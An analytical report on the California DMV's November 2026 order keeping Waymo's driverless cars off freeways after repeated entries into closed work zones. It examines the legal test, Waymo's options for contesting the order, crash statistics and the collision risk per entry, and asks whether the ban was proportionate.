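The DMV has not said publicly which sections it used. Section 228.22(c) appears to contain a drafting error, because it concerns deployment permits but refers to a hazard from "autonomous vehicle testing". Waymo would gain little by pointing this out, since section 228.24(b)(9) gives the DMV a similar power and correctly refers to deployment.

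The DMV could also have acted on the ground that the cars posed an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech notes. But it would then have had to give 30 days' notice for the deployment permit, and Waymo could have kept carrying passengers on freeways in the meantime. The finding of an imminent hazard allowed the DMV to skip that notice.

This test comes from rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). The trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International reported that some provisions took effect immediately and others later. The sections on immediate restrictions have no later start date, so they were probably in force before the May entries.

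Under the old rules, the DMV could immediately suspend a deployment permit if the cars' performance showed that they were "not safe for the public's operation". The new test is more specific and probably harder to meet. A separate section, which also appears to be new, lets the DMV restrict a deployment permit, so it can close one type of road to the cars and leave the rest of the service running.

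The DMV did not write the definition in response to these incidents. The lettering in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a marked-up draft, indicates that the definition was in the first proposal. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department opened that proposal for comment on 25 April 2025. That was more than six months before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

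### Why recurrence mattered

A single work-zone entry might result from an odd arrangement of cones or a passing truck that hid a sign. The DMV could reasonably let the cars keep driving while it investigated, particularly if the company had found and fixed the cause. Letting them keep driving was much harder to justify after a second set of entries.

The November entries showed that the cars could still drive into work zones after the June repair, and that Waymo had put them back on freeways without discovering this. Waymo's failure to find the problem matters because the DMV depends heavily on the company's own tests and data. Waymo changed its software again on 6 November, but the June repair had just proved inadequate, so the DMV had little reason to trust the new one without evidence.

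Waymo's cars returned to Bay Area freeways around the start of August, and the Burlingame incident happened about fourteen weeks later, if the DMV's date of 5 November is right. One incident is far too few for a reliable rate, but a second could easily have happened during an investigation lasting another fourteen weeks.

The DMV did not have to establish whether the June repair was incomplete or a later release had undone it, because the legal test concerns an operating condition rather than a particular bug. The result for a road crew is the same in either case.

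The DMV's argument is weakest on the risk of serious injury. Repeated entries make another more likely, but they are little evidence of how likely an entry is to hurt someone badly. On that point, the DMV cited the workers and equipment in the closures. It did not publish the cars' speeds or their distance from anyone on foot, so outsiders cannot check how large the risk was.

### Can Waymo contest the order?

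Waymo can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force while it waits. For an immediate restriction on a deployment permit, Waymo must make the request within five days of receiving the order, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of receiving the request. If Waymo received the order on 11 November, it had until 16 November to make that request, and the latest possible hearing date was 7 December. For the testing permit, it would have until 10 January 2027 to request a hearing.

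The DMV's director, or an officer or employee the director appoints, conducts the hearing, so Waymo would be asking the department to reverse its own decision. The rules describe what can happen after a hearing on a suspension or revocation, but not after a hearing on an immediate restriction.

Waymo's best argument would probably be that the known entries caused no injuries and do not show a substantial likelihood of severe injury. It could also offer to avoid all scheduled closures, or all freeways at night, and argue that this narrower restriction would be enough.

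Even if Waymo won that argument, its cars might stay off freeways, because the DMV may also restrict a deployment permit immediately if the vehicles are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. Waymo's November recall, which apparently covers the whole fleet, gave the DMV this second ground, independent of the imminent-hazard test.

Waymo has not publicly said that it requested a hearing. Its statements describe cooperation with the DMV.

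### The announcement and Waymo's reply

The DMV disclosed the restriction in an email on 17 November, six days after it took effect, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. By then the deadline to request a hearing on the deployment permit had probably passed.

The DMV must give public notice before it grants a deployment permit, according to Inside Global Tech, but the section on restrictions contains no such requirement. A company must tell the owners of affected vehicles, but this does little to inform the public when the company runs its own taxis. The delay kept road crews, and officials in other states where Waymo used freeways, from learning of a finding about danger to those crews. It did not leave driverless Waymos on California freeways, assuming the company complied from 11 November.

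In its reply, Waymo neither accepted nor disputed the finding. A spokesperson noted the lack of injuries and collisions on Highway 101 and said the company was working with the DMV to resume freeway service. The spokesperson also said that Waymo's surface-street service was operating safely and providing more than half a million trips a week.

None of this addresses the DMV's main point. The absence of injuries so far is relevant to the size of the risk, but the legal test concerns possible future injuries. Trips on surface streets provide little evidence about closed freeway lanes. Waymo came closer to disputing the DMV's description of the episodes as recurring when it elsewhere called them "largely isolated incidents".

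Waymo also stopped offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company said it began this pause on 11 November, the day of the California order, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). That was six days before the news broke. Waymo did not say how long the pause would last, but said it was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

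Waymo can end the pause in those three cities without California's permission. It would still have to explain that decision to NHTSA, because keeping the cars off freeways is also its interim remedy in the November recall.

### What Waymo must show

To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, MyNewsLA reports. This domain is the set of conditions the cars are designed to drive in, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.

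The DMV based its finding on construction zones, but its demand is broader, so Waymo will not satisfy the department by fixing only how its cars drive in those zones. The reference to emergency vehicles probably reflects the I-280 incident.

Under section 228.22, Waymo must submit data describing how it has dealt with the deficiencies. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The section doesn't specify a number of test miles, a type of test or a deadline for the DMV's decision. By contrast, a robotaxi company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must normally submit an updated safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles.

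Even 25,000 miles would be weak evidence about a failure this rare. If a car entered a closed lane once in every 250,000 freeway miles (a hypothetical rate), a 25,000-mile test would miss the problem about nine times in ten. Waymo could make a better case by driving past hundreds of real closures with specialists at the wheel and reporting how often the specialists had to take over.

As of 18 November, the DMV had given no timeline for its review, Potter reported. Waymo filed its second freeway recall the next day without a finished repair. To return its driverless cars to California freeways by early December, Waymo would have had about two weeks to finish the repair and convince the DMV that it worked.

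## How dangerous the entries were

The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard, while Waymo says its cars crash far less than human drivers. Both can be right, because a fleet with a low overall crash rate can still be dangerous in one rare situation.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's published safety data. The table compares their crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

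| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records. Because people often don't report crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It also weights the human rates toward the districts where its cars drive most, which raised them by 18% to 29% in data up to July 2024, according to Waymo (2025). This weighting is reasonable because taxis work mostly in dense areas where crashes are more common, but it makes the size of Waymo's advantage depend partly on a model.

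*Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found a large safety advantage for Waymo. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

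Neither comparison covers freeways. Teoh and colleagues left freeways out because Waymo's driverless cars did not drive on them in those years. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets only, and says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

Waymo does not specify whether its 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. If they do, the comparison slightly overstates Waymo's safety advantage. Its figure of 841 fewer injury crashes is correct only if it applied the surface-street rate to all 271.3 million miles, and freeways are safer for human drivers. In the 50 largest US urban areas, the rate of fatal crashes is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways, according to the company's research, described in *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026).

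### A good average and a rare failure

Waymo's advantage varies by crash type even on surface streets. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo sorts crashes into 11 types, none specific to work zones.

An invented example shows how little a rare failure can change the average. Suppose human drivers have 0.004 injury crashes at closed lanes per million miles, and Waymo's cars have 50 times as many, or 0.2. Adding 0.2 to Waymo's published rate of 0.67 gives 0.87, which is still 77% below the human rate and reduces Waymo's overall advantage by only five percentage points.

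Crash statistics also leave out near misses. A car that drives through a closed lane at 65 mph without hitting anything adds no crash to Waymo's record, and if the company counts freeway miles, the drive lowers its crash rate per mile.

Some of Waymo's advantage comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines crashes of driverless cars from several companies that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven vehicles. Counting only driverless cars with people inside raised the 28% to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that its advantage on airbag crashes is just as large. That is a good answer for crashes in general, but the lack of passengers doesn't make a car any safer for road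 workers in its path.

The record also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says these constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo says combining versions is normal practice in vehicle safety research, because smaller samples give less certain results. But the DMV had to judge the software on the road in November, and the published data stop in June.

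### Deaths and injuries in work zones

In 2024, 850 people died in work zones in the United States, down from 905 the year before, according to FHWA's *2026 National Work Zone Awareness Week* (2026). Of the dead, 673 were drivers or passengers and 169 were pedestrians or cyclists, a group that includes workers on foot. More than half of the fatal crashes happened at night, and about 39% of fatal work-zone crashes from 2022 to 2024 happened on interstates.

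Injuries are far more common. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Highway Work Zone Safety* gives about 96,000 work-zone crashes and 37,000 injuries for 2022. Both figures may be too low because they come from a national sample that can miss some cases, according to the Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse's *Work Zone Data*.

Estimates of how many victims were workers differ widely. CDC appears to count 105 workers among the 136 pedestrians killed in 2022, or 77%, while the Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse cites analyses that put the share at up to 38%. Only workers hit by passing drivers are relevant to robotaxis, but the national data do not separate them from workers hit by construction vehicles, according to the Clearinghouse.

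*Fatal injuries at road work zones* (2017), from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, counted 609 workers killed at road work zones nationwide from 2011 to 2015 and listed California among the four states with the most deaths. California is the most populous state, so it would probably rank high even if its work zones were no more dangerous than others.

None of these figures measures how often human drivers enter closed lanes. Many of the deaths may have happened in open lanes. Rear-end collisions, for example, accounted for 22% of fatal work-zone crashes in 2024, and they can happen when traffic slows before a closure.

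The National Academies' *Modern Solutions to Safe and Efficient Work Zone Travel* (2025) gives one work-zone death for every 4 billion vehicle miles, based on 857 deaths in 2020. Those figures imply 3.4 trillion miles, which is roughly all the driving in the country in a year, so the rate can't be used as the risk of driving through work zones. The risk per mile there must be much higher.

A fair comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers would divide each group's entries by the number of closures it passed. The public data do not allow this for either group. National crash databases do not record human drivers who enter a closed lane and leave without hitting anything. Waymo's cars have 24 known entries, but the number of closures they passed is not public. The entry rate would be one in 1,000 if they passed 24,000 closures, and one in 10,000 if they passed 240,000.

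Waymo could probably work out its own rate from its driving logs. A road agency could measure the human rate by putting cameras at a sample of closures.

### No collisions in 24 entries

No collision is publicly known from any of the entries. Claims Journal reported Waymo's statement that there were none, but that statement covers only the eleven entries in the autumn. The calculation below assumes that none of the 24 cars hit a person, a vehicle or a machine, and it does not count hitting a cone as a collision.

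If each entry carries the same risk of a collision, *p*, and the entries are independent, the chance of 24 entries without a collision is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The table gives this chance for several values of *p*, and the last column gives the chance of five entries without a collision.

| Assumed risk per entry | Chance of no collision in 24 | Chance of no collision in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 95% |
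| 5% | 29% | 77% |
| 12% | 5% | 53% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 45% | almost zero | 5% |

With no collisions in 24 entries, the upper limit on the collision risk is about 12% per entry at 95% confidence. If the risk were higher than that, 24 entries would pass without a collision less than 5% of the time. Waymo's statement covers only the eleven autumn entries, and if only those count, the limit rises to about 24%.

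The entries were probably not independent. If several cars drove through the same closure on a day when the crew was far from the cones, they all escaped for the same reason and together provide little more evidence than one car would. The known entries fall into five groups by date, if the first eight autumn entries count as one group. Counting each group as a single case raises the limit to about 45%. That is probably too pessimistic, since those eight may have happened at several places over five weeks.

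These percentages are upper limits, not estimates. The true risk could be much lower, or even zero. If it were one in 1,000 per entry, 24 entries would almost always pass without a collision. The 24 entries are enough to show that entering a closure does not usually end in a collision, but too few to distinguish a small risk from a moderate one.

Even a small risk per entry adds up over repeated entries. The table shows the chance of at least one collision in ten further entries. At least ten entries are known to have happened in California in 2026.

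| Assumed risk per entry | Chance of at least one collision in ten entries |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 12% | 72% |

The DMV's legal test concerns severe injury, which not every collision causes. A car that scrapes a parked truck at low speed may hurt nobody, while one that hits a worker at freeway speed would probably kill them. Waymo could narrow the range considerably by publishing each car's speed and its distance from the nearest person. A few passes within several feet of a worker would be strong evidence of danger, even without a collision.

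### Was the ban proportionate?

The best argument for the ban is that the failure happened again after a repair. Waymo's crash record is little evidence that the failure is safe, because the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and the crash counts exclude near misses. Road workers bear much of the risk, although they did not choose to ride in the cars and gain nothing from a faster trip. The ban also causes limited disruption because the service can continue on surface streets.

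States suspend the licences of individual drivers who repeatedly drive dangerously, although no state bans human drivers as a group from freeways because some of them kill people in work zones every year. Waymo's fleet is more like one driver than thousands, because the cars share software and can repeat the same mistake, as seven of them did on one day in May.

Opponents of the ban can argue that the DMV gave too much weight to a few alarming incidents in which nobody was hurt. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, made a similar case before the ban. He said regulators should judge the technology on data from millions of miles, not on "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. He also complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated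 cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

Adkins was responding to the study by Teoh and colleagues, which did not cover freeway driving. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe", since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The DMV also had more than one video to consider, with at least ten known entries in California.

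The more serious objection is that the ban may push riders into cars with human drivers. At the rates Waymo publishes, moving surface-street trips from Waymo to human drivers would add about three injury crashes per million miles, and about one serious-injury crash per five million miles. Waymo also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying automated cars early prevents more harm than waiting for them to become much safer.

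A rough calculation shows when this objection would succeed. Suppose one entry in 100 leads to a serious injury. The 24 entries would then cause 0.24 serious crashes on average. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on surface streets. Dividing that by 2.3, the ratio for fatal crashes, gives about 0.09 on freeways. If Waymo's cars had no other serious freeway crashes, moving about 2.7 million freeway miles to human drivers would do as much harm as the 24 entries.

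Waymo's cars may well have driven more than 2.7 million freeway miles during the period of those entries. If they did, and every rider switched to a human driver, the ban would do more harm than good under these assumptions. But riders can still take a Waymo on surface streets, where its cars have about 0.01 serious crashes per million miles. If only one freeway mile in ten moved to a human driver, Waymo's cars would need to have driven about 27 million freeway miles for the ban's harm to equal its benefit. If each entry also carried a 5% risk of serious injury, they would need to have driven about 130 million.

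The objection is reasonable, but it depends on numbers Waymo has not published. Waymo knows its freeway mileage, can see how bookings changed after the ban, and could estimate the risk per entry from its sensor recordings. Without those numbers, the DMV had good reason to put more weight on a known, recurring fault than on a possible shift to human drivers.

A narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars off stretches with scheduled closures, might have preserved most of the benefit of the freeway service. But the June repair had already included a similar measure, so the DMV would have had to trust that approach again.
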